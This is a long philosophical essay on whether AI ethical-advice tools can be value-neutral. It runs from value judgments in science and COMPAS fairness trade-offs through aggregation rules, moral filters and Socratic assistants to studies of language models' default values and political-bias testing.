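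Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that researchers make value judgments before they have a probability to report. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a fourth as a control. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling too few of the doubtful slides cancerous would make dioxin look safer than it is and lead to weak regulation, while calling too many cancerous would lead to needless regulation. One re-examination, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

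Douglas thinks it is often impractical for experts to record their doubts about each slide and carry them through to the final figure. Studies of causes of death, for example, rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. She also endorses Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough.

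Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepts that critics have found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Her defence relies partly on the form in which advisers have to report and partly on the difference between private and public decisions. Both points also apply to tools. If a lunch tool can only label dishes green, amber or red, and the evidence puts a dish near the border between green and amber, someone has to decide which label to give it. A scientist may simply find herself 80% confident of something, but publishing that figure is an action, and she can ask beforehand what will happen if it is wrong.

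In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson extends the debate to machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to predict new ones. A program that recognises human shapes can be wrong a quarter of the time if it only switches on office lights, but it would have to be nearly perfect in a self-driving car. Johnson concedes that computers may suit Jeffrey's proposal better than people do, because a human scientist cannot keep track of exact probabilities for everything and so takes some claims for granted. But she replies that most programs do more than report probabilities, since people use them to sort and classify. She also argues that values can enter earlier, for instance through the loss function, a formula that sets how heavily each kind of error counts while the program learns.

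Statisticians have designed some loss functions so that a program scores best by giving the true probability, regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, these loss functions would all lead to the same answer. Real programs have neither, so the designer's choice among them still affects which cases the program gets wrong.

Johnson's main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates for American judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It seems to fit Jeffrey's proposal, because its makers treat the score as one step in an assessment and leave the decision to the court. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed over 7,000 of its scores and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that several reasonable standards of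 fairness conflict with one another.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, but only 20 of the 100 in another. A program catches four fifths of the future reoffenders in each group, and four fifths of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of those who won't reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of those who won't reoffend. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, its designer cannot equalise all three figures and has to decide which matter most.

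Jeffrey's reply does remove one of the designer's judgments. If a tool reports well-tested probabilities, its designer need not decide how bad a miss is, because each user can apply the threshold rule according to how bad each kind of error would be for her. Rudner's rejoinder seems too strong when applied to the program, which can output 0.8 without accepting anything. But the firm that releases the program has accepted that its probabilities are good enough to rely on, and how good they need to be depends on what people will use them for. Douglas's point also still holds, because somebody had to classify the slides.

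General conclusions about what such programs can do carry the same risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which scores were low. If researchers wrongly infer that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up more effective policies, while the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that harm the people they are supposed to help.

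### How should the tool combine the scores?

Suppose now that every probability is correct. The tool still needs a way to turn them into a recommendation for Flora, and the usual method is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. As before, the quinoa has run out, and the salmon has a total of 3.9. The chicken scores 7 for animals if its farm is free-range and 1 if it is not. If there is only a 10% chance that the farm is free-range, the chicken averages 1.6 for animals, which gives it a total of 4.0. The tool therefore recommends the chicken, even though there is a 90% chance that it came from a factory farm.

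A more cautious tool could compare the dishes by their worst possible outcomes. At worst, the chicken has a total of 3.7, so this tool would recommend the salmon. Statisticians call this approach minimax. Jeffrey thought it was far too pessimistic as a general policy but sometimes wise, and he regretted that nobody had explained when. Flora's weights don't determine how cautious the tool should be, because they describe how much she cares about animals, the climate and cost, not how she feels about taking chances.

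A similar gap appears even if there is no uncertainty at all. Suppose that dish A scores 9 for animals, 8 for the climate and 1 for cost, and that dish B scores 6 for all three. Flora's weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A weighted sum gives

A: 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.1

B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.0

The tool recommends A. If the designer had made it judge each dish by its worst score, A would get 1 and B would get 6, and the tool would recommend B.

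The worst-score rule ignores Flora's weights, so a defender of the weighted sum could object that it solves a different problem. But other rules use the weights and still favour B. One raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which gives 9^0.5 × 8^0.3 × 1^0.2, or about 5.6, for A and 6.0 for B.

| Rule | Dish A | Dish B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7.1 | 6.0 | A |
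| Weighted product | 5.6 | 6.0 | B |
| Worst score | 1 | 6 | B |

The rules differ in how far a good score can make up for a bad one. A weighted sum sets no limit on this, a weighted product makes it harder, and the worst-score rule prevents it. People disagree for moral reasons about how much to allow. Someone who thinks ethics means doing the most good overall may let a low price or low emissions offset some suffering. Someone who thinks animals have rights may believe that no saving could excuse cruelty, and would want a rule that excludes any dish below a minimum score for animals. Designers with these views would have reason to build the tool differently, so the choice of rule meets the test for an essential value judgment.

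### The values, the options and the way the tool presents them

Flora's tool lets diners enter their views on animals, the climate and cost, but not on farm workers' wages or religious rules about food. A value that the tool does include may still be in the wrong form. In the original story, Flora begins to doubt her assumption that ecosystems have only instrumental value, meaning they matter only as a means to something else. If she came to think that a river matters in itself, a climate score based on emissions would not capture her concern.

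O'Neill and colleagues also imagine Flora visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken for her. On similar visits in the past, Flora has regretted not thinking of the cook's feelings, and a good adviser might remind her of that. A tool that had only her three weights would not take her grandmother's feelings into account.

The way the designer divides up the list of values also affects the ranking. Suppose the tool starts by giving every value the same weight. With three values on the list, animals get a third of the total. If the designer replaces "climate" with separate entries for emissions, water and land, the list has five values and animals get a fifth, so they count for less when the tool ranks the dishes, even though nobody decided that they should.

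Someone also has to decide which options to compare. According to the abstract of a talk at the July 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy, scientists who advise governments do more than report probabilities for hypotheses that policymakers have given them. They also help choose which actions and outcomes to consider, and even help put numbers on how good the outcomes would be. The talk's main example was the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Similarly, a lunch tool that ranks only the dishes on the menu will never suggest a half portion or the café next door.

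Adding a dish to the list of options can even change how the tool ranks the others. Suppose a diner cares equally about animals and cost, and the tool gives the cheapest dish on the menu 10 for cost, the most expensive 0, and the others a score in proportion to where their prices fall between the two. Pasta costs $18 and scores 8 for animals, and a burger costs $10 and scores 4. If they are the only dishes, the pasta gets 0 for cost and the burger gets 10. The pasta averages 4 and the burger 7, so the burger wins. If the restaurant adds a $50 lobster, the pasta's cost score rises to 8 and its average to 8, while the burger's average stays at 7. The pasta now wins, although its price hasn't changed and the diner has no interest in lobster.

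Defaults also influence people, as automatic pension enrolment in Britain showed. If Flora says nothing about cost, the tool could ignore price, give it the same weight as everything else, or copy what other diners chose, and each option suits some people better than others. An AI model has defaults even if nobody wrote them down. The studies reviewed in *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found that language models have consistent value preferences of their own.

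The tool must also show its results in some order. O'Neill and colleagues point out that every format will have some influence because order affects how people reason. Alphabetical order would put the chicken at the top of Flora's menu and the salmon at the bottom. Shuffling the dishes for each diner would spread the advantage of appearing first evenly among the dishes and help make the tool's overall effect neutral, but every diner would still see one dish first.

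### Can the designer hand these choices to the user?

The researchers who discussed the heart scan recommend turning every such choice into a setting. They suggest a switch that lets users choose whether they prefer false positives or false negatives, so that a doctor and a scientist can each set the same program to suit their work. They think that telling users what the designer assumed is not enough if the designer could have let them choose.

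Designers can often leave a value judgment to the user. The threshold for flagging a patient, for example, is easy to adjust, and reasonable people want different ones. *Early-Stage Ovarian Malignancy Score versus Risk of Malignancy Indices*, a study of ovarian cancer scores, notes that a 10% threshold for sending a woman to a specialist means accepting up to nine false alarms for each cancer found, and that physicians vary widely in the threshold they choose. A designer who fixes the threshold imposes a judgment that physicians could have made for themselves.

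But someone also has to design the setting. The switch has only two positions, although the threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the designer replaces the switch with a slider, she has to choose where it starts, how to label its ends and what to say about the consequences of moving it. She can avoid choosing a starting point by making users choose a position, but that is more work for them, and some will give up or pick anything to get past the screen. She must also decide which choices deserve a setting. Twenty settings with three positions each give about 3.5 billion configurations, and few diners would want to explore them while ordering.

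Users may also be unable to answer. The researchers concede that asking people for ethical judgments in numbers can be too difficult or impractical, and say that the designer should then at least make the assumptions transparent. Rewording the question can help. A man who could not say how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer may still be able to say how high his risk would have to be before he wanted a biopsy, and the method that Vickers and colleagues use calculates the first answer from the second. The brightness threshold is harder to ask about, because a cardiologist has views about missing heart disease but probably none about grey levels. She could set T sensibly only if someone had worked out how it affects the diagnosis. And an engineer who has reused an old component without knowing about the choice inside it cannot hand that choice over to users.

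But many of these choices make no difference in a particular case, and a tool can check whether they do. On Flora's original menu, the quinoa wins by the weighted sum, the weighted product and the worst score, so she doesn't need to choose between those rules. With dishes A and B the rules disagree. The tool could then show her that A is better for animals and the climate but very expensive, and let her decide whether that rules it out, which she can do without knowing any mathematics. The designer still has to decide which rules to try, but Flora makes the judgment that determines which dish is recommended.

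### Is outside influence inescapable?

O'Neill and colleagues argue that, in practice, nobody can fully personalise such a tool. Flora can enter her values, and the tool may adapt to her over time, but unless she built all of it herself, other people created its initial design. Firms, standards organisations and economic pressures determine which tools she can choose from. Designing each tool involves a vast number of value judgments, and she will be unaware of many of them and unable to inspect others. The tool may narrow the range of actions she considers. Using it could change her core values without anyone intending it, or keep them from developing as they otherwise would have. This can all happen without bad faith, but people with an agenda would also have an incentive to build tools that steer their users.

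They add that Flora could probably never confirm that the tool serves her values. She can test it on easy cases, where she already knows what her values imply. But she bought it for the hard cases, where she has no independent answer to compare with the tool's. They conclude that even under favourable conditions, the tool is highly likely to promote values other than hers without her being able to tell how.

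There is a strong argument that a complete tool could not have neutral content. A designer might remove one value judgment by adding a setting, but designing the setting would require others, and she could not ask the user about all of them. Some parts of the tool, such as the alphabetical sorting and the arithmetic, still need no value judgments.

The argument has less force against neutral treatment. Other people's values can influence a tool without making it serve anyone badly. If the designer chose the weighted sum because of her own moral outlook, but every reasonable rule would have picked the quinoa, her outlook did Flora no harm. Whether a tool serves some users worse than others depends on how often such choices change its advice and whose advice they change. Designers can measure this, at least roughly, by changing one choice at a time and seeing which users get a different recommendation.

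Outside influence also comes from sources other than software. Without the tool, Flora would choose from a menu that the restaurant had written and arranged, after listening to friends with strong opinions. A tool's influence may be more worrying because it is harder to see and because the same design choices affect everyone who uses it. But no adviser could meet a standard of freedom from all outside influence, and such a standard would give nobody a reason to prefer a careful tool to a careless one.

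Neutrality of treatment is therefore better understood as a matter of degree. O'Neill and colleagues have shown that a tool like Flora's will never be completely neutral, but some tools come much closer than others. A designer can make the tool serve more of its users well by adding farm workers' wages to the list of values or by having the tool point out when the rules conflict.

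## Why does neutrality end once the user's values are set?

Once Flora has entered her weights, the tool can recommend what to order. Its recommendations now serve one person's particular values, however carefully its designer avoided taking sides. There are several reasons to stop calling it neutral. It recommends a course of action, and would do the same for someone with terrible values. Its advice also depends on an interpretation of what she means by words like "welfare", and using it may change what she cares about.

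### From "if" to "order the quinoa"

The argument from conditional advice relied on the word "if". Flora and the cattle farmer can both accept that the quinoa is the best option *if* one starts from her weights. But Flora's screen just reads "Order the quinoa", and the farmer doesn't think anyone should do that. Getting from one statement to the other looks easy:

1. If Flora gives those weights to animals, the climate and cost, she ought to order the quinoa.
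2. She does give them those weights.
3. So she ought to order the quinoa.

The second premise only reports what Flora entered, so the argument seems neutral on whether her weights are right. Shackel (2014), in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, uses an argument of the same form to show the flaw. Suppose a man stands to inherit his rich aunt's money. If he wants to poison her, he ought to give her cyanide. He does want to poison her. So he ought to give her cyanide. The conclusion is plainly false. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem, because if such arguments worked, people could make it true that they ought to do something merely by wanting the result.

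The philosopher John Broome has an influential answer, which depends on how much of the sentence the word "ought" covers. Let E stand for having the end (killing the aunt), M for taking the means (using cyanide) and O for "it ought to be that". The two readings are:

narrow scope: if E, then O(M)

wide scope: O(if E, then M)

On the narrow reading, anyone who has the end ought to take the means. On the wide reading, as Way explains it, a person must either intend the means or not intend the end. The poisoner can meet this requirement by giving up his plan, so it doesn't follow that he ought to use cyanide. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome also includes the person's beliefs, saying rationality requires that if we intend an end and believe some means is necessary to it, we intend the means.

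The same reasoning applies to Flora, even though the quinoa is the best of four dishes rather than the only way to act on her concerns. Her weights and the facts show that she should either order the quinoa or reconsider her weights. The advice "Order the quinoa" leaves out the second option. That is fine if her weights are good enough to act on, but deciding whether they are requires a value judgment. This judgment is easy to miss because most people would find Flora's weights reasonable, but it is obvious in the poisoner's case.

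A designer who claims that a person's own values settle what she ought to do is taking a side in a dispute about ethics, and many users would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls views of this kind desire-based theories. Value-based theories hold instead that what people ought to do depends on what is really worth pursuing. The two disagree about a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button would do it. According to desire-based theories, he ought to press it.

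Philosophers also disagree about whether people have any reason to make their choices fit their ends. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, looked for an argument that requirements of rationality always give people a reason to comply, and found none that satisfied him. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, unlike Broome, thinks that some of these requirements are narrow in scope, but he too concludes that there is no general reason to comply with them.

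The best defence of the plain recommendation comes from Shackel's own solution. He thinks Broome's answer removes too much, because if no kind of "ought" attaches to the means, reasoning about means cannot guide anyone's actions. He therefore separates two kinds of "ought". A move has "correctness" when it follows the rules of a game such as chess, while "directivity" is the full "ought" of ethics. Using cyanide is correct given the poisoner's aim, but he ought not to use it. A designer could say that "Order the quinoa" is only a claim of correctness. Drivers already understand satellite navigation this way. They take "turn left" to mean that this is the way to the address they typed, and nobody takes it as approval of the trip.

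This defence works if users understand the advice in that way. But the Encyclopedia notes that when people deliberate or get advice, they are usually asking what they ought to do, not what would make their attitudes consistent. Flora wants to do the right thing. If she takes "Order the quinoa" as telling her what she ought to do, she reads more into it than the arithmetic supports.

The tool could always state the condition: "By the weights you entered, the quinoa comes first." Flora and the farmer could both accept that. The tool could also help by inviting her to reconsider the weights. Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to prompt this kind of reconsideration. Someone who sets her advisor to follow utilitarianism, the theory that people should do as much good as possible for everyone, may be advised to give away half her income. She might give a third instead, or decide that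 she isn't a utilitarian.

That only works if the tool treats her values as open to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he must kill a rival to do so. If he can change neither the intention nor the belief, he can be consistent only by intending to kill the rival. Similarly, a tool that treats the user's weights as fixed can only suggest changing the lunch.

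A tool that always makes its advice conditional on the user's values avoids endorsing them, at least in words, but it can still help her act on them. "If you want to poison your aunt, use cyanide" is conditional advice, and it may be all the help a poisoner needs.

### The saint and the psychopath

Giubilini and Savulescu raise the objection that their own proposed advisor, which applies whatever criteria its user enters, would work as well for a psychopath as for a saint. A tool that treats all values neutrally does this by definition, so the objection is that neutral treatment is a bad aim. O'Neill and colleagues add that helping people act on badly misguided values can make them morally worse. For example, a landlord who wants to cheat his tenants but keeps misreading the law may do less harm without good advice.

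Giubilini and Savulescu respond by proposing moral filters. The advisor's makers would consult moral experts while programming it, and the experts would choose basic principles to limit the criteria it accepts. It might, for example, refuse to recommend killing or stealing. Within those limits, users could follow whatever principles they liked.

Critics might ask what justifies filters in an advisor that otherwise leaves morality to its users. Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a culture or group. But they argue that filters are compatible with it, since a relativist can still think some moral systems are better than others. They also argue on practical grounds that liberal societies protect people's lives and require tolerance so that people who disagree can live together, and that these societies enforce such rules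 against citizens who don't accept them. An advisor could likewise apply these rules to users who don't accept them.

They admit that such filters would sometimes be wrong, because killing can be justified to defend other people, and stealing to save someone from starvation. But they argue that these cases are very rare, and that a user who knows the advisor can't help with them is no worse off than she would be without it. Later versions might distinguish a justified killing, such as killing a man who is about to blow up a building, from a terrorist attack.

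In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt that the exceptions are so rare. A filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses, and a filter against all violence could stop the advisor from recommending that someone tackle an armed attacker. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible starting point for filters, but point out that hardly any principle holds without exception. Since people don't agree on which principles are basic, whoever sets the filters has to favour some moral views over others.

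A designer has to interpret even the rule "never recommend killing" before programming it. If the rule covers animals, the tool can recommend only one of the four dishes on Flora's menu. If it covers only people, the designer has taken a side in the argument her friends were having.

The designer must therefore either add filters, which take sides against some users, or let the tool help people do wrong. The most promising way out is a narrower neutrality that covers only values that respect other people's basic claims. The town in Patten's example, which opened its field to any team sport, could still ban a sport that regularly injured passers-by, and few people would call that favouritism. In the same way, a lunch tool could serve vegans and farmers equally well and still refuse to help a poisoner. This is probably what most defenders of neutral tools want. But it gives up equal service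 to *every* set of values, and someone must still decide which claims are basic and who has them, when vegans and farmers disagree about whether a chicken has any.

Filters matter most to people who never configured the tool. Giubilini and Savulescu let users set their own criteria partly out of respect for their autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. The aunt has autonomy too, but she entered no weights and never saw the advice. Less dramatic cases are more common, such as a clinician whose settings affect her patients, or someone who plans a dinner with the tool's help and so chooses for all the guests.

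Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that users could share the advisor with partners and close friends, so that when a user books a restaurant, for instance, it would take into account that their partner is vegetarian. This helps people the user already wants to consider, but not the poisoner's aunt, because he would not invite her to add her preferences.

People who don't use the tool can also lose privacy. O'Neill and colleagues warn that detailed records of users' moral views could reveal patterns that allow others to predict the views of non-users. For example, a landlord might want to predict whether a prospective tenant is likely to respect property, and could turn her away based on data about people like her.

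### What does "animal welfare" mean?

Suppose the user is as decent as Flora. She has given animals half of the weight, but the tool can't use the number until it has a measure of how well a dish does by animals. Imagine that a steer goes through 50 units of suffering over its life and provides 250 kilograms of beef, while a chicken goes through 10 units and provides 2 kilograms of meat. These figures are invented, but they show how the measure affects the order:

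| Measure | Beef | Chicken | Worse for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering per animal | 50 | 10 | Beef |
| Suffering per kilogram | 0.2 | 5 | Chicken |

Flora's original scores for animals, 5 for the beef and 1 for the chicken, fit the per-kilogram measure. If the tool counted per animal instead and the two scores were swapped, the chicken's total would rise from 3.7 to 5.7 and the beef's would fall from 3.4 to 1.4. Suppose the quinoa has run out and the salmon's total stays at 3.9. The tool would recommend the salmon if it counted per kilogram and the chicken if it counted per animal, and Flora's weights would be the same in both cases.

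Counting per kilogram makes more sense for someone who wants to cause as little suffering as possible, since she eats a portion and not a whole animal. Someone more concerned about how much any single creature endures might prefer to count per animal. Either way, the tool must also compare the suffering of a steer with that of a chicken. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that Flora may sympathise more with cows than with chickens but regard this as a bias herself. The tool would copy that bias if it learned from her reactions, so it would have to follow her considered view to correct it.

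Interpreting a user's values is a factual matter when the user has a definite meaning in mind. If Flora means suffering per kilogram, a tool that measures it adds no values of its own. But Flora may never have thought about how to count animals, and then there is no correct interpretation yet. If the designer picks a measure for her, he decides part of what her concern for animals amounts to.

Other moral words have the same problem. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, point out that concepts such as death, guilt and being a person already contain moral ideas and have several interpretations. They think software should warn users of this, drawing on dictionaries, records of how people use language, and experts in ethics. A warning would help Flora, but someone would still have to decide which interpretations to show her.

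Two diners can also enter the same weights and mean different things. Suppose both give animals half the weight, but one objects to suffering and the other to killing. A tool that measures suffering will rate free-range chicken far above factory-farmed chicken, which is useful to the first diner. The second thinks killing either bird was wrong, so he doesn't care about this difference. He cares whether an animal was killed for the meal, which the tool doesn't measure.

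The tool must also deal with conflicts and exceptions. Liu and colleagues argue that moral values conflict every day and that almost every principle has exceptions, so an advisor would have to handle a huge number of combinations. Even ten principles form 45 pairs that could conflict. Weights settle some of these conflicts, but they reflect what a user generally cares about and may not suit an unusual case. O'Neill and colleagues suppose that if Flora's grandmother has cooked a chicken for her, eating it might be the best choice by Flora's own values. A rule for when a grandmother's feelings matter more than a chicken's life would be a moral rule, and Flora has not given the tool one. If she typed only a sentence about her concerns into an AI model, the model would have to fill in the rest from its training.

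The tool could ask her about each doubtful case. That would be the most faithful approach, but it would take time, and her answers might depend on how the tool asked.

### Values that change

Asking users to enter their values assumes that they already have them. Many people work out what they think only when asked, and the questions can influence what they decide. Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor might offer a person looking for a restaurant several ethical criteria, such as animal welfare and fair-trade food, and record which she chose. Someone who had never thought about fair trade might choose it because it was on the list.

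Giubilini and Savulescu welcome this influence. They hope the advisor will help users develop morally, for instance by describing what admired people did in similar situations, and that it might even become a "persuader". Although it starts from each user's own principles, they see this as a first step towards moral views that are less relative to the individual. That change might be good for users, but a tool that brought it about would not have a neutral effect.

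Liu and colleagues object that the proposal treats a person's moral values as static. They draw on research that describes two systems behind people's choices, one that attaches learned values directly to actions and one that estimates what an action will lead to. How much each system contributes varies with the time available, the person's experience and the difficulty of the task. As a result, people judge similar cases differently depending on the situation and how someone describes the case, including whether the harm involved physical contact. Liu and colleagues conclude that a person constructs her values as she needs them, and that there is no moment when she is free of such influences and can enter her "true" values.

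Values also change permanently over longer periods. Liu and colleagues mention the effect of watching a video of George Floyd's murder. A user could update her settings after such a change, but she would find it hard to notice exactly when her values had shifted, and she might act on outdated advice in the meantime.

A defender of the advisor can answer that people want help because their judgments are unstable. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which racist intuitions distorted the judgments of people committed to equality. Those people would presumably want an advisor to follow their commitment and ignore the intuitions. Liu and colleagues reply that people can see a situation in several ways, with no objective standard for which is best, and need this flexibility to cope with new circumstances.

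The psychological evidence shows that moral judgments vary, but it can't show that every variation is worth respecting. People often disown some of their own reactions, and an advisor could help them avoid acting on those reactions. But the tool needs a rule for telling a lapse from a change of mind. Suppose Flora gives animals half of the weight on a quiet Sunday, four fifths after a documentary about factory farms, and one fifth when she is hungry. The tool could use her latest answer, the average, or the one she gave when calm. The documentary might have upset her so much that she exaggerated, or it might have taught her something. A rule that discounts strong emotion will serve her well in the first case and badly in the second.

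Lara and Deckers also expect that people, who are already reluctant to revise their values, would be even more reluctant if they thought a reliable machine had based its advice on those values. Once the user had chosen her values, her only remaining decision would be whether to accept the tool's recommendation. If the tool also learned from what she ordered, it would partly be learning from its own advice. Flora would order the quinoa because the tool recommended it, and the tool would treat the order as evidence that it had her values right.

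### Could the tool just ask questions?

Lara and Deckers propose an assistant that starts with no list of values and gives no verdicts. They model it on Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs and compared himself to a midwife for other people's ideas. The user proposes an answer, the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, and the user makes the final decision.

If Flora said she would have the local beef because it was better for the climate, the assistant might ask for her evidence that its footprint was smaller than the salmon's. It would also look for vague concepts and logical errors, and it could explain the main ethical theories' positions on eating meat. It could warn her if she was too tired or hungry to think clearly. Once she had made a decision, it could advise her on how to carry it out.

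Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops this proposal and claims that the assistant would be neutral about "substantive" values, or views about what is good or right. It would be committed only to procedural values, such as consistency, clear concepts and respect for evidence. Lara adds "cognitive" empathy, the ability to work out what other people think and feel without necessarily wanting to help them. Lara worried that conversation with software was then still slow and sometimes ineffective, but today's AI models can easily hold such a conversation.

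Questioning solves some of the problems. The assistant gives no verdict, so it doesn't have to drop the condition from its advice. It can also ask Flora what she means by welfare, and it may teach her something. O'Neill and colleagues worry that if she ate her grandmother's chicken only because a tool recommended it, without understanding why, the act might have less moral worth and she would be no better prepared next time.

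But the procedural values are still values. In criticising machines that would make people's moral decisions for them, Lara and Deckers themselves observe that it is not a logical error to deny that consistency is good. An assistant that presses its users to be consistent therefore relies on a judgment that logic alone doesn't support. Lara also holds that moral values must be justifiable from a viewpoint that gives everyone's beliefs and interests equal consideration. This is a substantive moral principle, and someone who thinks she owes more to her family than to strangers, or that only her own interests matter, might reject it.

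Lara discusses the objection that without substantive values, nobody could tell whether the assistant had improved anyone, since a psychopath might just learn to argue better. The reply is that many widely accepted moral positions would fail the tests of consistency, clarity and evidence. This makes the assistant more useful as a teacher, but it weakens the claim to neutrality, because eliminating many common moral views makes the remaining ones more likely to prevail. A cruel but consistent view might still pass the tests.

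The assistant would also suit some people better than others. Lara accepts that only people who agree to some extent that an unexamined life is not worth living will want to use it. Giubilini and Savulescu's Catholic, who wants to know what Church teaching implies for a particular decision, would get a series of questions instead of an answer. Even Socrates' conversation partners sometimes gave up. Lara recalls that Euthyphro ended their conversation because he was in a hurry. Flora might also have too little time for the questions, since a waiter is standing next to her.

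Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue in *Rage against the authority machines* that the design of a moral advisor "is not neutral", because it influences how users relate to the advice. They distinguish "authority machines", which encourage people to accept advice at face value, from "inspiration machines", which help them think for themselves. In their example, Rahij could tell his friend Sonja that it is raining or point to the window so that she sees it herself. Either way she learns that it is raining, but if he tells her, her belief depends on trusting him.

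Whether advice is phrased as a question or a statement doesn't determine which kind of machine gives it. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but most people would hear a recommendation. And telling a diner that steak is right because it will bring the most pleasure can make her notice that this was her reason and wonder whether it is a good one. Landes and colleagues also point out that the force of a question depends on who asks it. If Rahij jokes that Sonja should check her statistical tests, she laughs and forgets about it, but she has good reason to check if a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. An assistant must have enough standing for users to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they treat them as orders.

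Landes and colleagues still prefer the Socratic model, because they want advisors to improve people's moral motivation and think questions do this better than instructions. This preference doesn't conflict with their claim about design, because they aren't aiming for neutrality. Lara already accepts part of that claim, recommending that the assistant not look like a human or animal or imitate their emotions, so that users don't become attached to it.

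These precautions concern how the assistant asks questions, but what it asks about also matters. If it asks about animals whenever someone chooses beef but never asks about cost when someone chooses quinoa, it will push people towards quinoa without recommending anything. A careful designer could have it question every choice with equal persistence, but would then have to decide which objections to each dish are serious enough to mention, and Flora and the cattle farmer would disagree about which ones are.

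## Do AI advisers follow the values their users give them?

Researchers ask an AI model the same question with and without stating the user's values, then compare the answers to find out which values the model's advice reflects by default and whether the user's values replace them.

### Models that know nothing about the user

Fisher and colleagues argue that a model cannot be politically neutral even before it has any information about its user. They argue partly on philosophical grounds that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are also political views, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. People also could not confirm that a model was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot see its makers' intentions.

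Models learn from text written by people with opinions, and then from the ratings of people who may be biased themselves. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a one-sided reply.

These points vary in strength. If neutrality rests on tolerance, that rules out neutral content but not neutral treatment. Fisher and colleagues accept that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who admit they start from tolerance. The point about silence counts against neutral effect. The technical points show that current methods leave some bias, but not that neutrality is impossible.

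Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. The table applies their eight approximations of neutrality to the question "Should the government tax beef?"

| Approximation | Applies to | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One reply | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | One reply | It explains how food taxes work | The facts it mentions can hint at an answer |
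| Reasonable pluralism | One reply | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | One reply | It takes a side and labels the reply as slanted | A labelled slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | One model | It answers vegans and farmers alike | It ignores what each of them wants |
| Reflective neutrality | One model | It answers each user from that user's outlook | It can entrench what they already think |
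| System transparency | One model | The developer publishes the model's leanings | Users who know about a leaning can still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | All models | Users choose among models with different leanings | In 2025 most models leaned the same way |

Fisher and colleagues also tested several models from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o gave several views on 99% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without flagging it on 21%. The researchers thought questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69% of them.

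Models' default values also show in the reasons they give. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas from an online forum and sorted their reasons into 60 values. The ten most common values made up 82% of models' mentions but only 35% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22% of models' mentions and under 6% of people's. The models' verdicts matched people's well where people agreed with one another but much less well where they disagreed, which is where someone is most likely to want advice.

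Asking a model about its values is a poor way to discover these defaults. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then a set of concrete dilemmas. All ten models gave more weight to tradition and to kindness to people close by in the dilemmas than on the questionnaire, and nine gave less weight to conformity.

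### How companies test for even-handedness

The July 2025 order on government AI gave companies a reason to measure political bias, although Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that how to comply was unclear. Two large developers published their methods for measuring it that autumn.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that pairs requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as requests about Democratic and Republican health policies. Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six, graded whether the two replies in each pair were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also recorded how often each model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused a request.

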